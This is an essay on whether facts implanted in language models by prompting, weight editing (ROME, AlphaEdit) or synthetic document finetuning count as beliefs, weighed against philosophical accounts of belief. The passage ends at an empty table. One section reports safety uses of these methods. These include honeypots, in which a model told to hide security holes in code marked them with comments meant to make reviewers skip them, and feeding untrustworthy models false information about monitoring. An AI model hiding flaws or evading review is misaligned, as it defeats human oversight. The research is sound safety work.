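# Whether implanted or edited facts in language models count as beliefs, and whether unlearning removes them

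## What belief means here, and how facts are put into a language model

Developers can alter a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, so that it treats a statement of their choosing as true. Such a statement is called an implanted fact, and it is often false. A much-used example is a set of false instructions for baking cakes. Most recipes call for an oven at 350°F and butter at room temperature. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on thousands of machine-written texts in which bakers use 450°F and frozen butter, and the altered model then gave similar baking advice. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used a longer version, in which bakers also add olive oil, vinegar and boiling water to the batter. They classed it as "egregious",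 their category for facts that openly conflict with basic knowledge.

Does the altered model believe that cakes bake at 450°F, or does it only produce the sentences a believer would? If the developers later retrain it until it stops giving that advice, is the belief gone, or has the model only stopped expressing it? The answers depend partly on what a belief is and partly on exactly what the developers did to the model, which takes a few terms to describe.

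### Weights, activations and prompts

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To produce an answer, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The prompt usually includes the user's question, the conversation so far and the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt.

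A language model's weights are its settings, often billions of numbers, which stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes from a particular prompt, so they change with the prompt. A fact that the model holds permanently must therefore be stored in the weights somehow, while its use on a given occasion shows up in the activations.

Developers set a model's weights by training it. In pretraining, they start from random values and gradually adjust the weights over a vast body of text, so that the model gives more probability to the tokens that come next. After a model has processed enough recipes, "350" becomes a likely continuation of a sentence about cakes and ovens. Finetuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Developers use it to turn a pretrained model into a chat assistant, and they can also use it to implant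 a fact.

### Taking something to be true

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief as, roughly, the attitude of taking something to be the case or regarding it as true. Belief requires no reflection, so someone who believes that cakes bake at 350°F still believes it while asleep.

The standard of correctness for belief is also truth, so a false belief is a mistake in a way that an unfulfilled wish is not. *Are language models rational?* (2024) uses this standard to separate beliefs from the other things that a mind or a model may represent. Someone reading a novel, for example, represents many things they don't believe. So even a clear finding that a model represents "cakes bake at 450°F" would not show that the model believes it, since it might represent the sentence as fiction or as a common error.

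Much of the argument about what else belief requires turns on a distinction between two sides of a state's causal life. The upstream role of a state is how it arises, persists and changes, above all in response to evidence. Its downstream role is what it does once it is there: which conclusions it feeds, what its owner says, how its owner acts. For a human baker, the upstream role of the belief about 350°F includes learning it from a cookbook and giving it up after a run of burnt cakes. The downstream role includes setting the dial, correcting a friend who says 450, and working out how long the oven needs to heat up. (The Encyclopedia's own words for the two sides are "backward-looking" and "forward-looking".)

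Philosophers disagree about which of these matters. On a dispositional account, believing that cakes bake at 450°F means being disposed to act, reason and perhaps feel the way someone who thought it was true would. A representational account requires an inner representation with that content, which the system uses in inference and planning as it would use a belief. Evidence-based accounts hold that a state is a belief only if its owner has the capacity to revise it rationally when the evidence changes. The Encyclopedia treats dispositionalism as the special case in which only the forward-looking relations define belief. A dispositionalist can therefore accept that most beliefs come from evidence but deny that they have to.

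Engineers have mostly used downstream definitions without arguing for them at length. Wang and colleagues "loosely define" believing a fact as behaving consistently with it across a wide range of contexts, and add that it remains uncertain whether language models have beliefs in a meaningful sense. An earlier paper, *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), lists criteria for having beliefs that include sensitivity to new information (upstream) and some logical consistency (downstream). It also warns against setting the bar too high, because many strict definitions of belief would also rule out beliefs that real people hold.

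The distinction matters for implanted facts because the methods of implanting them differ so much. Two models might give the same answer about cakes even though one had a sentence added to its prompt and the other had a weight matrix altered by direct calculation.

### Placing the fact in the prompt

Prompting does not change the model's weights. For example, a developer writes in the system prompt that professional bakers use 450°F, and the model answers with that claim in its input. Slocum and colleagues had a Claude model write 20 system prompts for each false fact, each meant to be as convincing as possible. They kept the prompt that did best on a test in which the model reads a true description and a false one, then picks between them. They also tried pasting the entire description of the invented world into the prompt, which worked less well. Another variant added 20 sample exchanges,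 of which eight assumed the false fact and twelve gave true answers about unrelated things.

A fact supplied in a prompt is gone once the prompt is deleted, because prompting changes only the context. The 350°F figure from pretraining stays in the weights, so a prompted model has both figures available. This makes prompting a useful baseline. If a prompted model gets a perfect score on a test of belief, the test may be measuring how well the model follows instructions.

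### Rewriting one entry in a layer

Knowledge editing instead calculates a direct change to a few weights so that the model gives a new answer about one subject. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model stores a fact such as the location of Seattle's Space Needle. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, three times on each prompt. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the name of the subject, which made the right answer less likely. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one activation to its value from the normal run, to see how much more likely the right answer became.

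Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points, which suggested that the middle layers matter for recalling facts. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. At the subject's last token, the feed-forward parts accounted for far more of the effect than attention did, with peaks of 6.6 points against 1.6.

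The editing method that Meng and colleagues built on this result, ROME, treats the feed-forward part of one layer as a store of keys and values. Its first half turns the incoming activation into a list of numbers $k$, the key, which stands for the subject. Its second half is a matrix of weights $W$. Multiplying the two gives $Wk = v$, the value, which carries what the model has stored about that subject. To change the fact, ROME leaves the key as it is and makes the matrix return a different value for it:

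$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

$W$ is the old matrix and $\hat{W}$ the edited one. The key for the chosen subject is $k_*$, and $v_*$ is the value that the developer wants the matrix to return for it. The old matrix returns $Wk_*$, so the edit must add $v_* - Wk_*$ to that output. $C$ describes how the keys of ordinary text are spread out. It equals $KK^{\top}$, where $K$ is a matrix with one stored key in each column, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. $C^{-1}$ is its inverse, and $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row. The denominator of $\Lambda$ is a single number that scales the change to the right size. It cancels when the edited matrix is multiplied by $k_*$, so the result is $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, as intended.

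Many matrices would satisfy that condition. This one also keeps the squared error on the other stored pairs as small as possible, though not zero. For any other key $k$, the edit shifts the returned value by $\Lambda$ times $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$, which measures how much the two keys overlap. In a simplified case where $C$ drops out and all keys have length one, if the key for baking pizza overlaps with the key for baking cakes by 0.2, the value returned for pizza shifts by a fifth of the change meant for cakes. The method is called Rank-One Model Editing because the update is a single column multiplied by a single row.

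To find the key $k_*$, Meng and colleagues put about 50 short random openings in front of the subject's name and averaged the key activation at the name's last token. To find the value $v_*$, they searched for a vector that makes the new answer likely when it replaces the feed-forward output at that point. A penalty in the search discourages changes in how the model completes "[subject] is a", so that the subject stays the same kind of thing. Each ROME edit stores one association, and only in the direction from the subject to the answer.

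Trouble builds up when developers make many edits in a row, since each one disturbs its neighbours slightly. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, added a step that confines each change to directions the stored facts don't use. Write $\Delta$ for the change to $W$. AlphaEdit multiplies it by a projection matrix $P$ before adding it, and chooses $P$ so that

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 = V_0$$

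where $K_0$ holds the keys of facts to be preserved, typically 100,000 of them taken from Wikipedia, and $V_0$ holds their values. The equation holds because $\Delta P K_0 = 0$: the projected change has no effect on any of those keys. A picture in three dimensions helps. If every stored key lies flat on a table top, then a change that reacts only to the height of a key above the table leaves all the stored ones alone. The cost is that the new fact has to work with whatever part of its own key sticks up.

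To find $P$, Fang and colleagues compute $K_0K_0^{\top}$ and break it into directions (eigenvectors), each with a number (its eigenvalue) for how heavily the stored keys use it. They throw out every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.01, place the remaining ones side by side in a matrix $\hat{U}$, and set $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top}$. The change itself is the $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\|(W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2$$

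with $K_1$ and $V_1$ the keys and values of the new facts and $K_p$ the keys of facts edited earlier. The first term makes the new facts take hold, the second keeps the change small, and the third protects previous edits. A formula gives the solution directly, with no training run.

The guarantee that other facts are left alone is only approximate, because of the 0.01 cut-off, and it covers only the sampled facts. After 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, the share of correct results on prompts about neighbouring subjects, which the edits should not have touched, fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. With MEMIT, the older method for making many edits at once, it fell to 51.6%, so the projection helps a good deal. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same figure as Fang and colleagues. When they made more edits, performance held up to 3,000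 and deteriorated after about 5,000.

For the cake fact, AlphaEdit needs an instruction of the form "the optimal temperature for cake baking is 350F → 450F". This format suits a single figure much better than a story about frozen butter and boiling water, so Slocum and colleagues split their description of the invented world into separate clauses and turned each one into a one-sentence edit. Edits with too little context don't form a single account, but too much context makes the key represent the wording of the whole sentence instead of the subject, because the activation at a token depends on everything before it. Editing performed poorly in nearly all their later tests.

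### Training on documents from an invented world

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) puts a fact into a model's weights by training the model on generated text. The pipeline of Wang and colleagues begins with a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the chosen statement is true. The description has to cover the statement's consequences as well as the statement itself. Slocum and colleagues give the example of gravity falling off with the cube of distance, where the description must say whether the length of the year changes or something keeps it the same. If such questions are left open, the model that writes the documents may contradict itself.

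A language model extracts a handful of key facts from the description. For each fact, it lists types of document that might mention it, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It expands each type into specific ideas, then writes several documents for each idea. For the cake fact, one idea might be a chapter for trainee pastry chefs and another a magazine piece on buying an oven. This branching is meant to make the documents varied. Slocum and colleagues found that variety matters little for direct questions but a lot for whether the model applies the fact elsewhere.

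In the last step, the model criticises and rewrites each document, removing leftover placeholders and any passages that revert to the true facts. Wang and colleagues first reported that this revision made a dramatic difference, but they issued a correction in June 2025. A bug had kept the universe context from the model that wrote the first drafts, which made those drafts unusually bad. With the bug fixed, revision still helped, but less.

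The developers then finetune the target model on the documents as if they were more pretraining text. Training of this kind lowers the quantity

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights in training, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ in a document, and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the model gives to that token after reading the ones before it. The sum is large when the documents are surprising to the model and small when it predicts them well. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, or to cakes. The weights move towards whatever makes the documents easier to predict, and treating 450°F as the normal baking temperature is one thing that does. Memorising stock phrases would help too, which is part of the reason for having so many different documents.

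Slocum and colleagues usually trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens for a single fact, which cost roughly $80 to generate. A model trained only on documents about one topic tends to bring the topic up everywhere. In one example, the implanted fact concerned Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and the model mentioned the drug in an answer about choosing a career in healthcare policy. To reduce this side effect, they mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages, one for each synthetic document. They also put a fixed tag at the start of every synthetic document and left the tag's own tokens out of the training loss. The model then learns to produce such text when the tag is present, and mentions the topic less often without it, while still absorbing the fact.

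Apollo Research, a group that tests models for dangerous behaviour, describes the opposite problem in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*. Its models answered direct questions about an implanted fact correctly but did not use the fact in the test scenario it was meant for. To make the fact come up more readily, the group dropped the tag and, in some experiments, the web pages as well. It also used fewer, longer documents, about 9,600 of them with 2,100 tokens each. The group also reports problems that can arise in this kind of training. Between 2% and 10% of one model's answers trailed off into gibberish, and at one point the synthetic documents contained 439,000 mentions of the name Sarah Chen.

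Apollo's difficulty bears on the question of belief. A person can know something and fail to think of it at the right moment, so an implanted fact may still be in the model even when it is missing from a particular answer. It is just as easy to mistake frequent mention for belief, since a model that mentions 450°F at every opportunity may simply be too prone to raising the topic.

Of the three methods, SDF most resembles how the model originally learned that cakes bake at 350°F, which was by predicting text whose writers treated that as true. But pretraining text about cakes comes from many independent writers, some of whom disagree, while the synthetic documents are all generated from one description and the model trains on them over a short period. Whether that history counts against calling the result a belief depends on how much weight one gives to the upstream role.

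### Why developers implant facts, and what unlearning is

Much of the interest in implanting facts comes from AI safety research. One use is building test models with known peculiarities, which researchers call model organisms. For instance, someone studying how a model behaves when it assumes it is unmonitored can train that assumption into it and observe the results. Wang and colleagues also describe honeypots, situations designed to make a model with bad aims reveal them. In their demonstration, they implanted the claim that human reviewers always skip code below a comment telling them to ignore it. A model instructed to hide security holes in its code then sometimes added such comments, which marked the places to look. Developers could also give an untrustworthy model false information about a company's security and monitoring to make it easier to control.

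The remaining use is to overwrite dangerous knowledge. Wang and colleagues trained a model on false instructions for making ricin, methamphetamine and a Molotov cocktail, and for breaking into a high-security biological laboratory. Anyone who got past the model's refusals would receive directions that don't work. It matters a great deal here whether the true instructions are still in the weights. The same question applies to the cake example, because training in 450°F is also an attempt to replace 350°F.

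Wang and colleagues advise caution about using SDF outside research. Current models often express discomfort at the idea of being taught falsehoods, and models that come to expect it may stop trusting what people tell them. They recommend that any company using SDF on a widely used product tell the model it has done so, though not necessarily which facts are false.

They class this overwriting as a form of unlearning, which is further training or editing meant to make a model lose particular information without retraining it from scratch. The strictest goal is a model that behaves, under any test, like one that never learned the information.

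## The view that the right dispositions are enough

Suppose an SDF model recommends baking cakes at 450°F to anyone who asks, writes oven software that heats to 450°F, and warns a user that 350°F will leave the middle of the cake raw. On a dispositional account, the model believes that cakes should be baked at 450°F because it tends to do what someone with that belief would do, and it doesn't matter that developers produced the belief with machine-written documents.

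### Acting as if it were true

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes a short version of this view from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker (1984). On his definition, someone believes that P if they tend to act in ways that would get them what they want, whatever that is, if P and all their other beliefs were true. Wanting something is defined in a similar way, as tending to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true.

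The two definitions depend on each other because a single action never settles both what someone believes and what she wants. A baker who sets the dial to 450°F may want a good cake and think that temperature will produce one, or she may want to burn the cake and know that it will. We can tell which only from the rest of her behaviour, such as whether she meant to serve the cake to her guests.

Suppose the cake model aims to help the user bake well. If cakes did bake at 450°F, its recipes and oven software would serve that aim. In fact they produce charred cakes, as you would expect from someone acting sensibly on a false belief. This argument assumes that the model has aims. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine whether language models' outputs are stable enough to count as pursuing goals, and they don't find the evidence decisive.

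Stalnaker's definition places no conditions on where a disposition came from or what would end it. A cookbook, a blow to the head or a finetuning run could each produce a belief, provided that it left the person or the model disposed to act in the same way. This makes the account downstream-only, meaning that whether a state is a belief depends only on what the state does once it is there.

This definition counts a great many things as believers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call it "representationally lightweight" because it requires no particular structure inside the believer. They accept that even a simple program trained by reward could have beliefs on this definition, if it responded to changes around it in ways that promoted its goal. Some readers will want a stricter account for that reason. For the cake model, the definition's permissiveness matters less than it might seem, because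 the hard part is showing that the model consistently acts on 450°F.

### Beliefs as the best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationists consider the same behaviour from the viewpoint of an observer trying to make sense of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. We can apply the laws of physics, as when predicting a diver's path, or assume that the thing will work as designed. We can also take the "intentional stance", crediting it with beliefs and desires and predicting that it will act rationally on them. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if the intentional stance captures patterns in its behaviour that the other two methods miss.

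Predicting the cake model's answers from physics would mean tracing billions of multiplications for each one. It is much simpler to assume that the model thinks cakes bake at 450°F and wants to help, and we can also use this assumption to predict its answers to questions nobody has asked it yet. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain, Dennett accepts such attributions only where they explain more than treating the thing as a physical object or an artefact would. Being able to describe a thermometer as believing the room is warm therefore isn't enough to show that it has a belief.

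In Donald Davidson's version of the problem, an interpreter meets a speaker of an unknown language and has to work out the speaker's meanings, beliefs and desires together, from behaviour alone. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts this with David Lewis's version, in which the interpreter may use all the physical facts, including what goes on inside the speaker. The need to solve for meaning as well as belief complicates the case of implanted facts. Suppose the altered model says that cakes bake at 450°F, but whenever anyone asks for Celsius it converts this to 177°C, which is the correct equivalent of 350°F. If all its conversions differed from the standard ones in the same way, the best interpretation would be that it uses "°F" for an unusual scale and has no false belief about cakes.

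On a recent formulation by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions "sufficiently well" (quoted in Smolin and Wilder 2026, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*). In a comment on the Substack newsletter pauldfr, Goldstein argues that beliefs exist if the best theory of behaviour includes them, just as tectonic plates exist if the best theory of geology includes them. He therefore considers beliefs perfectly real even if no structured representation inside the system corresponds to them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, also hold that interpretationism doesn't require beliefs to have any particular inner correlate.

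Smolin and Wilder turned the idea into a measurement. They gave a range of language models 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might need a test for chronic kidney disease, players who might secretly be the werewolf in the deduction game Werewolf, and social science experiments with an unknown result. For every case they collected 16 different outputs, among them stated probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets at given odds. Then they checked whether one number per case, the model's supposed degree of belief $z$, could account for all of them. For a yes-or-no decision $j$ they assumed

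$$\log\frac{\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)}{1-\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where $a_j = 1$ means that the model takes the action, such as ordering the kidney test, and $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are constants for that question. If $\beta_j$ is positive, a stronger belief makes the action more likely. The action becomes more likely than not once $\log\frac{z}{1-z}$ passes $-\alpha_j/\beta_j$. With $\alpha_j = 0.69$ and $\beta_j = 1$, for instance, that happens when $z$ is about one third. A larger $\beta_j$ makes the switch more abrupt.

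The test was to estimate $z$ from a model's stated probabilities and use it to predict the model's decisions, and then to do the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the outputs correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions, which is some evidence that the varied answers came from a single opinion.

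The cases were all given in the prompt, so this result concerns opinions formed on the spot, not facts stored in the weights. The method could still be used on the cake model, by estimating its confidence in 450°F from its direct answers and then checking whether that estimate predicts what it writes in oven software. If the model had only memorised a reply to one kind of question, the prediction would fail.

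### Belief as something like a character trait

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel names this family of views and defends it more fully in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. Superficialism is the view that whether someone believes something depends entirely on readily observed facts, not on the underlying machinery. On behaviourist versions, even an object made of solid balsa wood would have beliefs if it always acted and reacted outwardly as a believer does. On Schwitzgebel's own version, the surface also includes conscious experiences, such as surprise, and dispositions to enter further mental states, such as drawing a conclusion or forming an intention. It excludes brain states and low-level architecture.

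Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. To be an extravert is to be disposed to act, feel and think as extraverts do. Something in an extravert's brain produces those dispositions, but a person with a very different brain and the same dispositions would be just as extraverted. How the person became outgoing doesn't matter either. Schwitzgebel says the same of belief, and adds that a believer need not have a causal history at all. The only exception is for theories on which a believer's history partly determines which dispositions they have, for example because the meaning of a speaker's words depends on what the speaker has interacted with in the past.

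One argument for this view appeals to intuitions about cases. Schwitzgebel imagines an alien whose insides are as unlike ours as possible. When it sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees, it recoils, refuses to buy a pair except as a joke, and thinks less of anyone who wears them. Most people would say that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous. Most people would also deny that a being with insides just like ours finds the dungarees hideous if it has no tendency to judge, avoid or criticise them in any circumstances.

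The other argument is pragmatic. People care what a friend believes because they care what the friend will do, feel and infer. Suppose Trina believes the dungarees are hideous, and Jordan has all the same dispositions but a different inner architecture. A stricter philosopher might say that Jordan only "schmelieves" it, but anyone choosing birthday presents would still want a word for what the two have in common. Schwitzgebel expects that people would use this shared word far more often than the two narrow ones, and suggests that "believe" had this broader meaning all along, or should have.

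Both arguments apply fairly well to implanted facts. Someone who relies on the altered model for recipes needs to know what it will recommend, and learning that the disposition came from 40,000 synthetic documents doesn't change what it will recommend. But the alien is stipulated to have the whole pattern of dispositions, while researchers have to find out how much of that pattern a model with an implanted fact has.

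### Five conditions for a machine

Schwitzgebel's full account includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, which a language model may lack. For machines he therefore offers a substitute, belief*, which depends only on behaviour and on cognitive dispositions that one can spell out in terms of behaviour. A language model has the belief* that P if it meets five conditions, here applied to the cake model:

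1. It consistently gives P, or something to the same effect, in reply to direct questions. The cake model should answer 450°F however the user words the question.
2. It frequently brings in P where P bears on some other output. A request for a birthday cake recipe, with no mention of temperature, should produce one that uses 450°F.
3. It rarely denies P, professes ignorance of it, or denies what plainly follows from it. The cake model shouldn't remark in passing that 400°F is too hot for any cake.
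4. When P and its other beliefs* plainly imply something that matters to the text it is about to write, it commonly reaches that conclusion. If the model accepts that a hotter oven takes longer to heat up, it should tell a baker to switch the oven on earlier than a 350°F recipe would require.
5. These dispositions are relatively stable "unless new evidence against the truth of P is presented". The cake model shouldn't retreat to 350°F because a user sounds doubtful.

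Schwitzgebel leaves the conditions vague on purpose, and holds that an ascription need only be good enough for the purpose at hand. In March 2025, he judged that language models did not meet them in general. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model first named iron, then gave iron the atomic number 27 and concluded that the element was cobalt. He found models very stable on common knowledge, such as the capital of France. Smolin and Wilder's measurements of coherence in the strongest models of 2026 suggest that his general verdict is out of date, but his contrast is still useful for implanted facts. Since neither models nor people are perfectly consistent, the fair comparison for "cakes bake at 450°F" is how steadily the same model holds ordinary facts of a similar kind.

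The stability condition also sets belief* apart from Stalnaker's definition. Two altered models might give identical baking advice until a user objects. One switches to 350°F after the user describes a dozen charred cakes and supplies thermometer readings. The other switches after the user types "Are you sure?" Only the second lacks the stability that belief* requires. The difference lies in how the state responds to evidence, which is part of its upstream role. Schwitzgebel's account of machine belief is therefore dispositional but not downstream-only. Whether a state counts as belief* depends partly on what would make the model give up the fact, though still not on how the model acquired it.

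This is in tension with his earlier paper, *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2002), where he was inclined to think that forward-looking dispositions are enough to say what believing is. Perhaps he can hold both views, since readiness to change one's mind at the sight of a burnt cake is a disposition that a believer has now, and so can be listed with the others. But it is a disposition to respond to evidence, which Stalnaker's definition doesn't include.

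### A model that never gives the fact up

A model could recommend baking cakes at 450°F in every context, no matter the evidence. If users sent photographs of burnt sponge cakes and a test kitchen reported 500 failures in a row, its answers would still attribute the failures to cheap ovens and recommend 450°F.

On Stalnaker's definition, this model plainly believes that cakes bake at 450°F, since everything it does would serve its users well if that were true. Whether it has belief* depends on how we read the stability condition. Taken literally, the condition requires stability only in the absence of contrary evidence, so the stubborn model passes. On a stricter reading, the dispositions ought to weaken in response to good evidence, so the model fails. Helton's *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It* (2020) takes the stricter view of belief in general, and Flores's *Why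 Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?* describes responsiveness to evidence as the orthodox requirement.

A model's current answers alone don't show which kind of model it is. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) makes this point with simple probability tasks, in which a model must estimate how often something happens. Someone who has seen 2 heads in 4 coin tosses and someone who has seen 32 in 64 will both put the chance of heads at 50%. If each then sees sixteen more heads, simple counting raises the first person's estimate to 90% (18 out of 20) but the second's only to 60% (48 out of 80). The experiments likewise give each state of a language model the same sixteen new observations and measure how far its prediction moves. For an ideal reasoner, resistance to change would equal the amount of evidence already seen. In the language models, it depended more on the form of that evidence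 and the question used to elicit the prediction than on the amount, and the largest models came no closer to the ideal than the smallest.

Schwitzgebel's pragmatic argument favours the stricter reading. If we care about beliefs because we care what someone will do, we should also care what they will do once the cakes start burning. But people cling to opinions about their children or their football team whatever the evidence, and we still call these beliefs. The stubborn model seems closer to those people than to someone with no opinion on baking. It has most of a believer's dispositions but lacks an important one, the disposition to change its view when the evidence goes against it.

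Actual SDF models sometimes come close to this case. Slocum and colleagues had them debate a second model that attacked the implanted fact, and found that they often argued back, citing details from the invented world. That alone doesn't show that they are unresponsive to evidence. An opponent's arguments are weaker evidence than a ruined cake, and a knowledgeable baker would defend 350°F in much the same way.

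### Between believing and not believing

On Schwitzgebel's account, believing something consists in matching a dispositional stereotype, the cluster of dispositions that people tend to associate with that belief. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, and someone who has only some of them may be in between believing and not believing. Moore and Botterill (2023) criticise the account in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, but identify its handling of these in-between cases as Schwitzgebel's main argument for it.

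One of Schwitzgebel's examples is Ellen, who studied Spanish at school and agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet when she talks about a male anarchist, she correctly treats *anarquista* as masculine. It is fine to say that she believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in a debate on grammar, but not if we want to know whether she will make mistakes when speaking Spanish. She is confident of the rule in one situation and confidently breaks it in another, which is different from being 60% sure of it. Schwitzgebel argues that once we have described all her dispositions, no further fact remains about what she really believes.

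Slocum and colleagues report a close parallel. They trained a model on the false claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model used the cube when it solved physics problems, but when they gave it a text making the same claim and told it to look for errors, it could identify the claim as false. On Schwitzgebel's view, both performances are part of the truth about the model, whereas someone committed to a yes-or-no answer has to treat one of them as misleading. A developer who wants the model to get certain calculations wrong may reasonably say that it believes the cube law, while one who worries that it will notice the deception should not say so.

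The same treatment applies to models that recite a fact without using it, as some of Apollo Research's did. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2017) describes a person who sincerely says that the working poor deserve as much respect as the well paid but doesn't treat them that way. On this account, full belief requires living accordingly as well as intellectual endorsement. A model that answers "450°F" in a quiz but writes 350°F into every recipe has even less claim to the belief, since it consistently acts as if the temperature were 350°F.

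Researchers who implant facts in models have reached a similar view without relying much on philosophy. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which replicates some of Wang and colleagues' results, describes language models as having "belief-like behavioral tendencies" rather than clear-cut beliefs that are easy to check. Schwitzgebel would add that human beliefs are often no more clear-cut.

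### The consistent actor

One objection is that if dispositions are enough for belief, an actor could count as believing what his character believes. An actor playing an eccentric baker can say and do everything that someone who believes in baking at 450°F would, night after night, without believing it. The Encyclopedia gives another example of behaviour that doesn't match belief: a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet about it.

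Dispositionalists reply that a disposition includes what someone would do in circumstances that haven't come up. The Muscovite would speak out if the political climate changed. The actor sets the oven at home to 350°F, and would stop a stagehand who was about to bake a real cake by the script. Schwitzgebel's 2002 paper discusses Joe, who has beer in his fridge but is too stingy to admit it. Joe still believes the beer is there, because he fails to say so only when a thirsty guest might drink it, and otherwise acts and thinks like someone with beer in the fridge. The actor, by contrast, behaves like a believer only on stage.

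Testers can tell a language model to stop playing a part whenever they like. Slocum and colleagues told each altered model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Models that held the false fact only in a system prompt then gave it up far more often than SDF models, which mostly kept to it except on some of the more egregious facts. The challenge is itself an instruction, which the prompted models obeyed as readily as the first, but this hardly helps the case that they believed the false fact. If one instruction switches a pattern of behaviour on and another switches it off, the model seems to be playing a part.

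Goldstein and Lederman's interpretationism complicates this a little. In the comment on pauldfr's newsletter, Goldstein argues that each conversation with a model is its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires. In that case there is no performer behind the character, and the agent in the prompted conversation might really believe the 450°F figure until someone challenges it. But an interpreter still has to explain the whole conversation. Perhaps the agent knew the usual figure and was following instructions, or perhaps it believed the 450°F figure and gave it up in response to one unsupported sentence. Both explanations fit the words equally well, but the second makes the agent less rational, which counts against it on an interpretationist view.

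The objector can also imagine an actor who never drops the part, even alone or with money at stake. If the actor is human, Schwitzgebel can point to inner life, because the actor privately thinks the line is false. Belief* leaves out experience, so the closest equivalent in a language model is any reasoning it writes before it answers. If the model also treats the 450°F claim as true in that reasoning, and would not do otherwise in any circumstance, a superficialist has to accept that the perfect actor believes* it. This is easier to accept than it sounds, because the model would use 450°F whenever it helped someone bake a cake.

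A more practical difficulty is that testers can only try some of the circumstances. A model might act as if it believed something in every test, then stop in a situation nobody thought to create. So even if the account is right about what belief is, testers could remain unsure whether they had found one. Looking inside the model may not remove this doubt. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that attempts to match inner features to beliefs are too fragile to stand on their own and need grounding in what the model does.

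### What to expect of edited and SDF models

By the dispositional standard, edited models mostly do not believe the facts edited into them. A ROME edit works only from subject to answer, so the model may reply "450°F" when asked the temperature for cakes but fail to mention cakes when asked what people bake at 450°F. When Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit, they often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without a coherent whole. Such a model may meet the condition about direct questions but fall short on relevance and implication, which makes it an in-between case at best. On this view, the edit falls short because it produces too narrow a range of dispositions, not because it changes the weights directly. If a future edit to a few weights produced the full range, the model would believe the fact as much as if it had been trained on many cookbooks.

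SDF has a better chance of producing a belief, because documents about ovens, bakeries and cookery courses train many of the relevant dispositions together. But the same training could produce a belief for one fact and an in-between state for another, depending on how much the fact conflicts with what else the model has learned. The cake fact conflicts with a lot of what it has learned. A model that believed it should start preheating the oven earlier, give a European reader 232°C, and adjust the baking time, unless the invented world supplied a reason not to. If the model writes 450°F at the top of a recipe but keeps the 35-minute baking time that suits 350°F, it has changed the temperature but little else that a believer would change.

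## How far implanted facts guide reasoning and action

On a dispositional account, an SDF model believes that cakes bake at 450°F only if the figure shapes its reasoning and actions as well as its answers to direct questions. Slocum and colleagues tested this as part of "belief depth", or how far an implanted fact behaves like one learned in ordinary pretraining. Their measure covers generality (whether the model uses the fact in related tasks and reasoning), robustness (whether it keeps to the fact under challenge) and the model's internal representation of the fact. Of the three, generality most plainly concerns whether the fact guides reasoning and action.

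### Testing whether a fact spreads

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, and compared prompting, AlphaEdit and SDF with the unaltered model. They sorted the facts into four classes by how plausible they would be to a model. Two of the classes depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its pretraining text ends.

| Class | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
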